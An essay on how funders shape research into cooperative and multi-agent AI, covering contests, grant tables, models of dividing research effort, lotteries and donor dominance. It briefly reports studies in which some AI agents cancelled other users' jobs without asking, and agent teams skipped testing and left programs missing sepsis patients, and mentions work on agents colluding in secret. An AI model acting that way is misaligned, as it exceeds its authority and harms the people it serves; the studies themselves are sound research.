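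Google DeepMind's influence is easy to overlook because the contests carry the foundation's name. The company co-sponsored both contests, its researchers built both simulators, and seven of the Concordia report's 18 main authors worked there. The language model also came from Google, although the organisers say they chose it after comparing its performance and cost with other models. Koch and Peterson found a similar pattern across AI, where companies and elite universities produce most of the benchmarks that others use. A company that knows a field well may build the best test, but it is also likely to design that test around its own tools and concerns.

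Neither contest gave its sponsors as much power as DARPA had. A speech laboratory that lost in 1987 lost a grant when little other funding was available, whereas a team that lost at Melting Pot missed a share of $10,000 and an invitation to co-write the report. The 2026 call gives its funders power closer to DARPA's, because applicants for up to $1 million must use agents and conditions that the funders consider realistic.

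### The cost of entry

Concordia's organisers tried to make the contest easy to enter. They limited how often an agent could call the language model and offered a notebook for people with little programming experience. Contestants received $33,000 in computing support. Even so, 14 of the 20 teams that answered a survey afterwards felt that limited computing had held them back.

The survey also found that teams that rated themselves highly at programming and at working with open-source code tended to finish near the top, while those that rated their knowledge of game theory highly did slightly worse than others. This is weak evidence, because few teams answered and they were rating themselves. But it fits the Melting Pot result, where careful programming beat attempts to train cooperative agents. A funder that wants economists and mediators in the field is unlikely to attract them with a coding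 contest.

Costs rise quickly with more realistic agents. The experiment described earlier, with 200 language-model agents trading in a market, would cost about $100,000. Few unfunded teams could afford to enter a contest on that scale. DARPA could let teams compete and then give the winner a grant, but many researchers would need a grant before they could compete, so DARPA would have chosen most of the contestants before seeing any scores.

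### From a contest to deployed agents

Suppose a company wants to know whether its purchasing agent will bargain fairly with other companies' agents. It would learn almost nothing from a high score in Melting Pot, since the winning rules applied to four specific games. Concordia is closer to the company's situation because its agents negotiate in words. Still, the hidden test had only 14 scenarios and one small model, and several teams reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios. Smith and his co-authors acknowledge that the low scores may reflect overfitting to the practice scenarios more than any basic limit on how well language models can cooperate.

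In Concordia, one language model decided what each action led to, and another assigned the scores. An agent might do well by writing in a style that these models favoured. In a deployed system, whether a payment happens does not depend on a model's judgement. The contest could not show whether an agent would do as well when its partner could take real money and leave.

### What realistic testbeds may fix in place

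The partners in the 2026 call put realistic testbeds first, and there is some historical support for that choice. Early AI researchers demonstrated their methods on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and according to Koch and Peterson, success on these seldom carried over to harder problems.

But small tests have also kept good methods going. AlexNet had nearly the same design as LeNet, a neural network from 1989 with about 10,000 adjustable parameters. AlexNet had 60 million, and graphics chips and far more data made it possible to train. If funders in the 1990s had supported only methods that worked on realistic images, they might have abandoned the approach that later succeeded. A method for teaching small agents to cooperate could be in the same position now. The call makes an exception for work with a credible way to scale up, but this requires applicants to know in advance how their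 method will scale.

The first good testbed from the 2026 grants may be hard to replace. Other teams will write software for it and tune their agents to it, and students will learn it because their supervisors use it. If its designers assumed that each agent has one owner, or that all agents communicate in English, later studies will tend to assume the same. Companies may also quote their scores on it in their publicity. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks model builders highlight often serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation.

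The measure of success may be the hardest part to change. In speech recognition, people can usually agree on which words someone said, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that people have to work out through deliberation what makes a system safe or aligned. The same is true of cooperation. A testbed for pricing agents could score the sellers' profits, the shoppers' savings or the sum of both, and each measure would produce a different winner. If the designers record all three, researchers who disagree about whose welfare counts can still use the same experiments.

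## Which problems stay unfunded

A lawyer studying how to prove that two pricing agents colluded fits neither the contests nor the 2026 joint call. If nobody else funds the work, it may become what sociologists call undone science. *Undone Science*, a 2010 article by Scott Frickel, David Hess and four colleagues, uses the term for research that funders and scientists neglect although a social movement or civic group thinks it worth doing. In one of its cases, people living near refineries in Louisiana collected air samples in buckets whenever a plant released fumes. Regulators judged air quality by long-term averages, so the residents had no accepted standard to compare with their measurements of short, heavy releases.

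The definition requires a group that would use the answer. Otherwise every paper that nobody has written would count as a gap.

### Four reasons for a gap

A problem can lack funding for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different response.

- Nobody asked. A tenant whose free AI agent bargains badly with a landlord's expensive one does not sit on a grants committee. A funder can fix this only by consulting people outside the field.
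- The call excluded it. The funder may have good reasons, but then another funder has to take the problem on.
- No good proposals came. The Cooperative AI Foundation had money left over in 2024 for this reason. Outreach and training may help, while a larger budget may not.
- Nobody can study it yet. In 2020 no researcher could observe two highly capable AI systems in a dispute. A funder can wait, or pay for the tools that would make the research possible.

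All four look the same from outside, because the papers are missing in each case. *Expert Survey* (2025), a survey of research priorities in AI reliability and security, tries to distinguish a lack of money from a lack of ways forward. The experts called an area tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvements. They rated some areas, such as AI supply chain security, as important but not tractable in this sense, and the survey's report suggests that governments should fund those with larger and longer grants. By that $10 million standard, the 2026 joint call has about enough money for one area, and its funders are spreading it over four clusters. The standard is only a guess, though, because nobody has yet spent the money and checked the results.

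### Nanotechnology without molecular manufacturing

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made nanotechnology famous with *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined tiny machines that would build products by putting molecules together in exact positions, an idea he called molecular manufacturing. In a technical book in 1992, he worked out designs for the machines' gears, bearings and arms, though nobody had built such a machine.

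In 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. US government spending on nanotechnology rose from about $270 million that year to about $1.2 billion in 2005. The initiative defined nanotechnology mainly by size, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which included a lot of existing work in chemistry, materials science and electronics. Hardly any of the money went to molecular manufacturing, which would use machines to place molecules. In 2003 the House of Representatives wanted a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final law required a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves. Chemists were already working on that.

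Drexler says scientists and officials took over the popular word "nanotechnology" and the excitement around it, then shut out the idea behind it. He thinks they were afraid of bad publicity. His first book had described machines that copy themselves out of control, and a 2000 *Wired* essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy had brought that fear to a wide audience. Scientists and officials whose research programme depends on Congress have good reason to avoid a subject that frightens voters.

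The other side thought the machines would not work. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued that a machine placing atoms one by one would need "fingers" to control all the atoms around the reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as enzymes do. Smalley answered that enzymes need water and cannot make most of the materials engineers want. Their published exchange ended in 2003 with Smalley complaining that Drexler and his followers had "scared our children", which suggests that publicity did matter to at least one critic.

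In 2006 a US National Research Council committee examined the dispute and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such manufacturing systems would perform. It recommended funding researchers who could connect the theory to laboratory demonstrations. This fits the third and fourth reasons for a gap better than simple exclusion does. Few of Drexler's supporters ran laboratories that could test their calculations.

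The reasons also reinforce one another. A young chemist who sees that an agency won't fund molecular manufacturing will not spend five years learning to write a good proposal on it, and the agency can then truthfully report that it receives no good proposals. A British grant suggests that this barrier could be overcome. In 2008 a research council funded Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who had publicly questioned Drexler's designs, to try assembling diamond structures atom by atom with a scanning probe microscope. The best-known advocates of molecular manufacturing could not get public money for this part of the programme, but Moriarty had a laboratory with the right equipment and a first experiment to propose.

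### What the Cooperative AI Foundation's grants cover

The term "cooperative AI" could change its meaning in a similar way, if the foundation that promotes it stops paying for some of what the founders had in mind. Its grants give some evidence about this. In July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published five project grants with their amounts, and the table below sorts them by four rules:

- Each grant has one main problem, taken from the project's stated aim and not from its title.
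- The method is what the researchers plan to do.
- The place is the country of the host institution.
- The amount is the whole award in dollars, at roughly the exchange rates of July 2025 ($1.35 to the pound and 9.6 Swedish kronor to the dollar).

| Grantee | Main problem | Method | Place | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finale Doshi-Velez, Harvard | Helping people negotiate in humanitarian crises | Learning agents and language models, tested with lay users and real negotiators | US | $214,000 |
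| Eugene Vinitsky, New York University | Adapting quickly to unfamiliar partners | Learning agents in a version of the board game Diplomacy | US | $151,000 |
| Mia Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | How AI acquires goals such as spite | Experiments on training | UK | $100,000 |
| Sophia Hatz, Uppsala University | AI's ability to coerce | Concepts, measurements and models of risk | Sweden | $67,000 |
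| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | Dangers to peace from interacting agents | Policy study | Sweden | $39,000 |

The largest grant, 37% of the $570,000 total, pays for AI that helps people cooperate. Doshi-Velez's team wants to extract key facts from messy case files and suggest how a coalition could form over several rounds of talks. This project and the Stockholm study, which is meant to inform diplomats, account for 44% of the money. The 2026 joint call would have excluded both, the first because it is a tool for human cooperation and the second because it is non-technical policy work.

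Three of the five grants, worth 36% of the money, deal with conflict: spite, coercion and threats to peace. That is more than the foundation's early plans suggested, since they drew mostly on machine learning. Hatz works in a department of peace and conflict research, and her project addresses Clifton's worry that commitment can support threats as well as bargains. The donor seems to have got some research on what was probably its original concern after all, though through smaller grants than the other two.

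Three of the five grants, worth 82% of the money, involve training AI systems. None of the five is mainly mathematical theory, and none is mainly about collusion, infrastructure for agents or unequal access to agents. The two American universities receive 64% of the money, and nothing goes outside the US and Europe.

Support other than project grants covers some of these apparent gaps. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 PhD fellows include one who will study the internal circuits that let agents coordinate in secret and another who will build a testbed with decoy agents that try to draw others into collusion. Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon works on theory. The foundation's blog reports an African fellowship that ended in June 2026, a workshop on AI for democracy that August and a memo on governing multi-agent AI in September. These show some continued interest in human cooperation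 and governance, but a workshop costs far less than a three-year project and produces less research. Work on unequal access is harder to find anywhere on the list.

### What such a count can miss

The table covers only five grants. It leaves out an older list of 12 grants, which ends in December 2024, and the four awards from 2025 that the foundation had not yet published. If one of those four were a $200,000 project in pure theory, theory's share would rise from zero to 26%.

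The more serious difficulty is that rejected proposals are private. The foundation may have made no grant on unequal access in 2024 because it chose to reject sound proposals or because nobody submitted any, and the list of winners would look the same in either case. The foundation could settle this without embarrassing anyone by publishing how many applications it received on each topic, how many were in scope and how many its reviewers thought good enough to fund.

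It is also hard to assign a topic to a single funder. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) acknowledges support from the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Foresight Institute, a Schmidt fellowship programme and several companies, including Sony, Microsoft and DoorDash. It also lists a contract with DARPA and a US Air Force laboratory. If each funder counted the paper as its own, the topic would look far better supported than it is. The work might well continue if one of them dropped the topic.

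### Can another funder fill the gaps?

The joint call's partners justified some of their exclusions by pointing to other sources of support. Some such support does exist for work on human cooperation. The Foresight Institute, which funds AI safety, invites proposals for agents that negotiate and enforce arrangements between people and AI systems, and for tools that help groups coordinate around what their members want. But applicants must show how their work makes multi-agent AI safer. Doshi-Velez's assistant for human negotiators might not meet that condition, since the parties to the talks are people.

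Theory probably has more funding options. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million, invites work from game theory, economics and computational complexity. A game theorist turned away from the joint call could apply there by connecting the work to alignment. Schmidt Sciences' general programme on trustworthy AI is also for technical research, so it might suit the theorist but would be of little use to the lawyer.

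Governance has more funding, though not necessarily for this subject. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the first awards from a group of American foundations that want the public to have more say over AI. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, is one of the recipients of $500,000, almost as much as the five cooperative AI grants combined. According to the announcement, every recipient had already shown that it could shape the conversation on AI. That favours established organisations, so a lawyer with an unusual idea about evidence of collusion would need to join one or persuade one to adopt the idea.

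Research on unequal access to agents only partly fits what each of these funders supports. Suppose a researcher wants to measure how much worse a tenant does with a free agent than with the best one available. Humanity AI's backers would probably care about the answer, but the project is an engineering experiment with a large computing bill. The funders who normally pay for such experiments have classed the subject as other funders' responsibility, so the project can go unfunded even if nobody opposes it.

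A problem can also receive funding through a call that does not mention it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million. The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, but one of the winners proposed a decentralised way to oversee networks of many agents. The lack of a dedicated call is therefore weak evidence that a problem is unfunded.

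### Topics and money across AI safety

If the gaps in a few funders' lists affected the whole field, they should appear in what researchers publish. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) sorted 69,290 papers published at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,182 were about AI safety. Only 19 of the safety papers were mainly about multi-agent safety, compared with 761 about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

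The most striking decline in share was in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal rational agent would reason and act. It fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. But the number of papers on it hardly changed while the rest of the field grew, going from six out of 34 to about eight out of 1,282. To keep its share, the subject would have needed about 226 papers in 2025.

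The classification method affects the small counts most. Silva had one language model classify the papers from their titles and abstracts, checked samples with a second model, and had a person settle the disagreements. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper for 98% of the corpus, but agreed less well on whether safety was central to the papers they kept. Each paper counts under only one main topic, so a paper on interpreting groups of agents might be counted under interpretability.

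The choice of conferences matters more, because Silva left out workshops, journals and preprints, where theorists of agent foundations often publish. The ten conferences also exclude AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems. The 19 papers are therefore better read as a count of the multi-agent safety papers that reached general AI conferences than as a measure of the field's size.

Definitions can affect the results just as much. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, used a broader definition of safety that includes robustness. When Silva compared the two datasets, only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety met the narrower definition. Most of the rest were classified as reliability or general machine learning.

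Racial harm, Silva's main subject, is a better example of undone science than agent foundations. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities. Researchers have found that some safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, work badly for people who write in African American English, but they published those findings as ethics research. This division comes partly from Silva's own rules, which normally classify work on social bias as ethics. But Silva also checked the papers' wording, and only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. So the research exists, but the people who design safety measures do not seem to use it. A funder could address this at little extra cost by requiring applicants to test new filters on several dialects.

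An online history of AI safety from July 2026 compares 79 grants, worth about $764 million, with keyword counts of preprints on each topic. Interpretability had received only about $1 million in grants that named it, but had roughly 37 times as many papers as that sum would predict. Agent foundations and governance had received more money than their paper counts would suggest.

Interpretability receives more money than the grant total of $764 million shows, because AI companies do much of the research with their own staff, whose salaries the total excludes. A general grant to a laboratory may also pay for interpretability without naming it. Governance grants often pay for briefings, training or a new institute, none of which appears in preprint counts. The compiler widened the keyword searches over time, which inflated some of the counts, and acknowledges that explanations of the trends are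 interpretation.

Safety papers in Silva's count rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, soon after chatbots reached the public. Several governments also set up AI safety institutes around that time, so the dates don't show whether funders or the technology caused the growth. The topics are more informative. Research on attacking and restraining models rose from 18% of safety papers to 60%, which makes sense once millions of people could try to misuse a chatbot. Agent foundations had loyal donors for years but no comparable change in what researchers could test, and it stayed at a handful of conference papers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organization working on agent foundations, turned mainly to public communication and policy in 2024 because its leaders doubted that technical research would succeed in time, not because the money had run out.

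On balance, this suggests that technology was the main cause. But the companies that made the new models also hired many of the people who study them, and salaries influence what researchers work on at least as much as grants do.

### What researchers study without a dedicated call

Two studies from autumn 2026 are examples of company-funded research on multi-agent safety. Both came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports AI safety research in general, and appeared before the joint call's partners had named any winners.

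*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a team of AI agents behaves as safely as a single agent. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000.

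The agents could not meet both targets, so they had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of those cases meant treating at least 27 people, and even a program that treated nobody else would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

A team of AI agents, with one manager and eight programmers, caught far fewer cases than a single agent running on the same model. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the difference was about 59 percentage points. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models tested, about 3 points. A company could not have predicted either result from the other or from tests of a single agent.

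The researchers traced much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the habit of leaving a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they noticed that it missed patients. Across all five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for testing, noticing problems and attempting repairs. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements first usually helped.

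The study treats the single agent's choice as correct. This is debatable because the team's programs saved money by treating fewer people, though most readers will accept the assumption for missed sepsis. The study also tests only Anthropic's models.

The joint call would not have paid for this study, because all the agents in a team work for one owner. Companies that sell teams of agents have an obvious interest in knowing when those teams fail, so the funders' decision to leave single-owner teams to others looks sound here.

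The second study is a harder case for them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share a scarce resource. The agents divided a computing budget among researchers, found urgent appointments in a full clinic, arranged group meals and trips, or tried to get software changes into a release before a deadline. The study compared these teams with a single agent that served everyone.

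On average, the teams did worse in all four settings. With the shared computing budget, a Claude Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for separate agents that could talk to each other and 7% for agents that could not. Larger groups became passive. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. Some models also cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking, although those episodes usually scored higher overall.

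In the clinic, where agents could read shared notes on the patients, Opus 5 teams did better without messages. Clearer instructions helped much more. Telling agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere and to book before ending the call raised Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. In the group-order setting, preventing agents from checking out before they had read their messages helped. Each fix was specific to its setting, so there is no general one to copy.

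This is very close to what the joint call asks for. The agents run on leading models, use tools, act for different people and depend on limited resources, and the researchers planned to release 74 of the 77 scenarios as a benchmark. Some of the research the call's partners want was evidently going to happen without their grants. The partners may still have influenced it a little, since Paliskara and colleagues cite the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks as a reason to take the subject seriously.

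An outside funder could make the most difference by paying for experiments. Running every scenario once in each arrangement takes about 5.4 billion tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. The researchers normally ran each scenario 20 times, which brings the total to 108 billion. If a million tokens cost $1 on average, testing one model would cost $108,000. Paliskara and colleagues write that most researchers cannot yet afford such experiments. Fellows at an AI company can, so without other funding the company's interests will strongly influence which of these questions anyone studies.

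In both studies, every member of a team runs on the same model. A tenants' association would think to change that, though one of the company's customers might never do so. A researcher with a grant could rerun the clinic scenarios with a leading model for some patients and a cheap one for others, and see who gets the appointments.

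## When few funders decide

A researcher who wanted to rerun the clinic experiment, with leading models for some patients and cheap ones for others, could apply to perhaps half a dozen funders. Five of them backed the joint call of 2026, so a single review might decide whether the experiment gets funded. That decision could be wrong because funders are poor judges of what scientists should study, or because too few funders are judging.

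### Who should choose the problems?

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist Michael Polanyi (1962) argued that scientists make the most progress when they choose their own problems. He compared research to a jigsaw puzzle with many helpers. If each helper takes away a share of the pieces, they will get nowhere, because few of the pieces in any share fit together. They work fastest when everyone can see each piece go in and look for the next. Scientists coordinate in the same way by reading one another's results. If a supervisor directed every move, the team would work only as fast as one person.

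Polanyi also thought it impossible to aim research at a practical goal. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science," he wrote, "you cannot shape it." In January 1945 a BBC panel programme asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical use Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. But the bomb fits his argument poorly, because a government had directed thousands of scientists to build it. He made an exception for emergencies and left out industrial and government laboratories, so his argument applies mainly to pure science in universities.

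His other evidence came from a committee. In 1945 the body that advised on government grants to British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped write the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. It recommended a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody in Manchester, where he was a professor of chemistry, ever told him this. He thought universities should appoint the best scientist available in any subject. Manchester had chosen four successive physics professors this way, and each worked in a branch of physics that was rare at the time. One committee's failure is weak evidence that every committee would fail.

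People who favour targeted funding reply that scientists choose problems their colleagues will reward. Polanyi judged scientific merit by plausibility, scientific value and originality, none of which depends on whether anyone outside science needs the answer. Companies fill some of the gaps, but only where they expect to profit. Neither group has much incentive to study the problems of a tenant with a bad AI agent. Targeting also need not lower quality, since Myers found no clear difference in productivity between targeted and open grants in American medicine.

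Polanyi's rule for expanding a subject also puts new fields at a disadvantage. He wanted funding to go to subjects with a growing number of distinguished scientists, but a subject that nobody has funded will have few of them. Weaver turned down biophysics for a similar reason.

Polanyi thought it made no difference whether money came from "a few sources or a large number of benefactors", provided that scientific opinion guided each grant. This opinion is spread across many scientists. Each can judge work in neighbouring subjects, the neighbours can judge work a little further away, and the overlaps form a chain from astronomy to medicine. In a field with a few dozen senior researchers, most of whom know each other, the chain is very short, and the funder's own advisers may make up much of it.

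### Two methods and ten researchers

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagines a group of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that X-ray photographs are more likely to work than building models, so they use X-rays. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure. Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the group should have divided its effort between the two methods.

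To put numbers on this, suppose ten researchers want a way to detect collusion between pricing agents. Method A looks inside the AI models and method B analyses the prices they charge. With unlimited staff, A would have a 60% chance of working and B a 40% chance. Each additional researcher halves the gap between a method's current chance and that ceiling, so A has a 30% chance with one researcher, 45% with two and 52.5% with three. If *n* people work on A and the rest on B, the chances are:

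*p*₁(*n*) = 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

*p*₂(10 − *n*) = 0.4 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰⁻ⁿ)

This is one of the two types of curve that Kitcher considered. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their chances of failing. With *N* researchers in total, the group should therefore choose *n* to maximise:

1 − (1 − *p*₁(*n*))(1 − *p*₂(*N* − *n*))

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that A works | Chance that B works | Chance that at least one works |
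|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.9% | 0% | 59.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 59.8% | 30.0% | 71.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 59.1% | 37.5% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 6 | 56.3% | 39.4% | 73.5% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The best division is six and four. A loses less than one percentage point when four people move to B, because A already had more staff than it could use.

Ambitious researchers can divide themselves the same way without a planner. Kitcher supposed that whoever solved the problem would win a prize, and that everyone using the successful method had an equal chance of getting it. As a method gets crowded, each person's chance of winning with it falls, so some people leave it. In his simplified version, where the two methods cannot both work, researchers settle close to *n* = 0.6 × 10 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 6. But researchers can only move to B if someone funds their work on it.

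Now suppose that one funder pays all ten researchers and wrongly believes that B is hopeless. It puts everyone on A, and the chance of success falls from 74.4% to 59.9%. If the funder instead thinks that B's ceiling is 4% when it is really 40%, it still calculates that two people should work on B, and the true chance of success is 71.8%. In this model, the large loss comes from excluding a method completely, which the 2026 call nearly does with small learning agents in simple games.

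Having several funders can protect a field from such an error. Suppose five funders pay two researchers each. Each funder has a 30% chance of dismissing B and putting both researchers on A. Otherwise, it puts one on each method. If the funders judge independently, the chance that nobody works on B is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If there were only one funder, and it chose the best division unless it dismissed B, the chance would be 30%.

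| Who decides | If B can use any number of researchers | If B needs at least four researchers |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| Five independent funders | 73.6% | 67.4% |
| Five funders that follow the same adviser | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The percentages are average chances that at least one method works. Five funders with a shared adviser do no better than one, because they all make the same mistake. Independent funders do badly in the last column, where B achieves nothing until four people work on it, because they will often pay for only two or three and waste the money. A large testbed may have a similar threshold, which is a good reason to fund one jointly. Funders who disagree are probably better for a new idea that one person could try out in a year.

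### Funding by lottery

Even a single funder can fund a varied set of projects if it leaves part of the choice to chance. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* tests this in a computer simulation. Each square on a grid represents a possible project, similar projects lie next to each other, and the height of a square represents the value of the result. Scientists hold grants for two to seven years and then propose the most valuable project next to their last one. They compete for money with newcomers, who start at random places on the grid. About one in five applicants gets funded.

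Avin compared five ways of choosing among them:

- An ideal funder knows the true value of every project.
- Peer reviewers pick the most valuable projects they can see, but they cannot see more than two squares beyond earlier work.
- A lottery picks applicants at random.
- An "old boys" rule renews every grant and never admits a newcomer.
- "Triage" gives half the money to the reviewers' choices and half to a lottery among projects they cannot see.

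Project values changed as the simulation ran. Repeating a completed project was worth nothing, and a major discovery made similar projects less valuable but opened a new area elsewhere on the grid.

After 50 simulated years, the lottery and triage had produced much more valuable research than peer review on grids of 100 by 100 squares or larger. When the simulation included all of these changes in value, the lottery and triage did about as well as the ideal funder. Reviewers kept funding work around old discoveries, where little of value remained, while the random choices found new areas. Triage still did somewhat better than peer review when reviewers could see four or five squares.

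Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, describes a study of Australian medical grants that gives another reason to doubt reviewers' precision. The study resampled the reviewers' scores to create 1,000 hypothetical panels, and only 255 of the 620 proposals that had won money won it in every panel. Some funders have already added chance to their selection process. *Mavericks and Lotteries* lists a stream of health research grants in New Zealand that began in 2013 and a Volkswagen Foundation scheme that changed its rules in 2017.

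Sakamoto objects that Avin's simulation gives lotteries an unfair advantage. In it, a scientist who fails to win a grant disappears and may be replaced by a newcomer with an unrelated idea. Real newcomers have usually trained in an existing laboratory and continue related work. Sakamoto built a more general simulation that included baseline funding, a small steady sum for every scientist. Combining peer review with baseline funding often worked better than combining it with a lottery, and the best balance depended on how easily outsiders could enter the field. Avin warned against basing policy on a single idealised model.

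The Cooperative AI Foundation's first fellowships were better suited to a lottery than its research grants, because it had almost three good applications for every place. Drawing lots for a few of those places would have given people with unfamiliar ideas a chance and created a fair comparison group for measuring what the fellowship achieved. A lottery would not have helped with research grants in 2024, when the foundation had more money than good proposals.

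### When one donor dominates a field

In 2008 the head of malaria at the World Health Organization (WHO), Arata Kochi, complained to his director general about the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation in a memo that leaked. *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008) reported that Kochi called the foundation's money crucial but thought its dominance could stifle the variety of scientific views and displace the WHO's role in making policy. He wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'", with each person's funding linked to that of the others. They therefore had a reason to protect one another's work, which made independent reviews hard to get.

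Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* reported that the foundation rejected the charge. The WHO also distanced itself from the memo and described it as the view of one department, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008). Kochi had an institutional interest in making the complaint, since his department was losing influence to the foundation. But a scientist who depended on Gates money would have risked more by making it.

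The amounts explain why he worried. The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008) reports that the foundation had spent about $1.2 billion on malaria research since 2000, or roughly $150 million a year, compared with an average of $84 million a year in the 1990s. The 1990s figure presumably covers all funders, because the foundation took its present form only in 2000. If so, one donor was spending nearly twice as much each year as the whole world had before. The foundation had greatly enlarged the field it dominated, and many of the scientists Kochi called a cartel might have had no malaria grant without it.

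The foundation's choices also affected what researchers tried to invent. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria* describes how the foundation then strongly emphasized a vaccine to stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease. A vaccinated person could still catch malaria but would not pass it on. Such a vaccine makes sense if the goal is eradication, but a parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child would probably prefer one that protects the child.

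Funding can also be concentrated among a few grantees. David McCoy studied $8.95 billion of the Gates Foundation's health grants from 1998 to 2007 and found that nearly two-thirds went to 20 organisations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Research Study Raises Questions About Gates Foundation's Health Grants*. Those organisations received an average of about $300 million each, compared with less than $3 million for the remaining 1,080 or so recipients. Philip Stevens, of the International Policy Network, dismissed McCoy as an activist who opposed private involvement in health. McCoy's views do not change the arithmetic, though the share cannot show whether those 20 organisations were the best ones to fund.

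A dominant donor can also do harm by leaving. The MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the largest private funders of nuclear security work, announced in 2021 that it would wind down its nuclear grants. Think tanks and university centres in that field had to find new money or shrink. Their earlier results were still as useful, but few other foundations were interested in nuclear weapons. Governments still paid for their own nuclear research, but they are unlikely to pay outsiders to criticise their policies.

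Cooperative AI is vulnerable in the same way, because the foundation's reserves at the end of 2024 would have run out in less time than it takes to complete a PhD.

### A shared outlook in AI safety

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the distant future had merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four activities that hold it together: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, publishing safety research, and running prize competitions. A student might read the forums, take the career advice, join an AI company and then publish research for the people who gave the advice.

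Donors support several of these activities at once. They can pay for forecasts of which risks are urgent, training for people who will work on those risks, and prizes for good arguments about them. The results can confirm what the donors already thought even if nobody distorts anything. However, the arrangement does not depend on one person's money. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried funded much of the community's growth in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund, and the community survived when his exchange went bankrupt that year.

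Its links with AI companies are older than the chatbot boom. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace much of its thinking to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Only a minority of people at either institute had a background in technical AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, introduced DeepMind's founders to his main donor, Peter Thiel, who then became DeepMind's first investor.

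The same people still fill many of the roles in AI safety, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. A small group of like-minded donors funds much of the training for new researchers. Many funders and researchers live in the same few cities and are often friends, former colleagues or partners. Transformer argues that such a close-knit community may mistake agreement for truth and concentrate on a few topics.

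Interpretability is one of its examples. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge of interest in one branch of it to the leaders of Anthropic and associated grantmakers. Academic language researchers complain that newcomers to this branch rediscover existing methods. The complaint is serious because repeating old work wastes years, which does more harm than a shared outlook that only produces unusual opinions. Hendrycks's explanation is harder to check, since people also choose interpretability because they can do it on a small budget, and companies employ many of its researchers directly.

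The community's defence is that few others would fund the work. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, and effective altruists took the subject seriously long before most academics. They also work quickly. A small group who trust each other can agree on a project in a day, while even the fastest conferences take about three months to review a paper.

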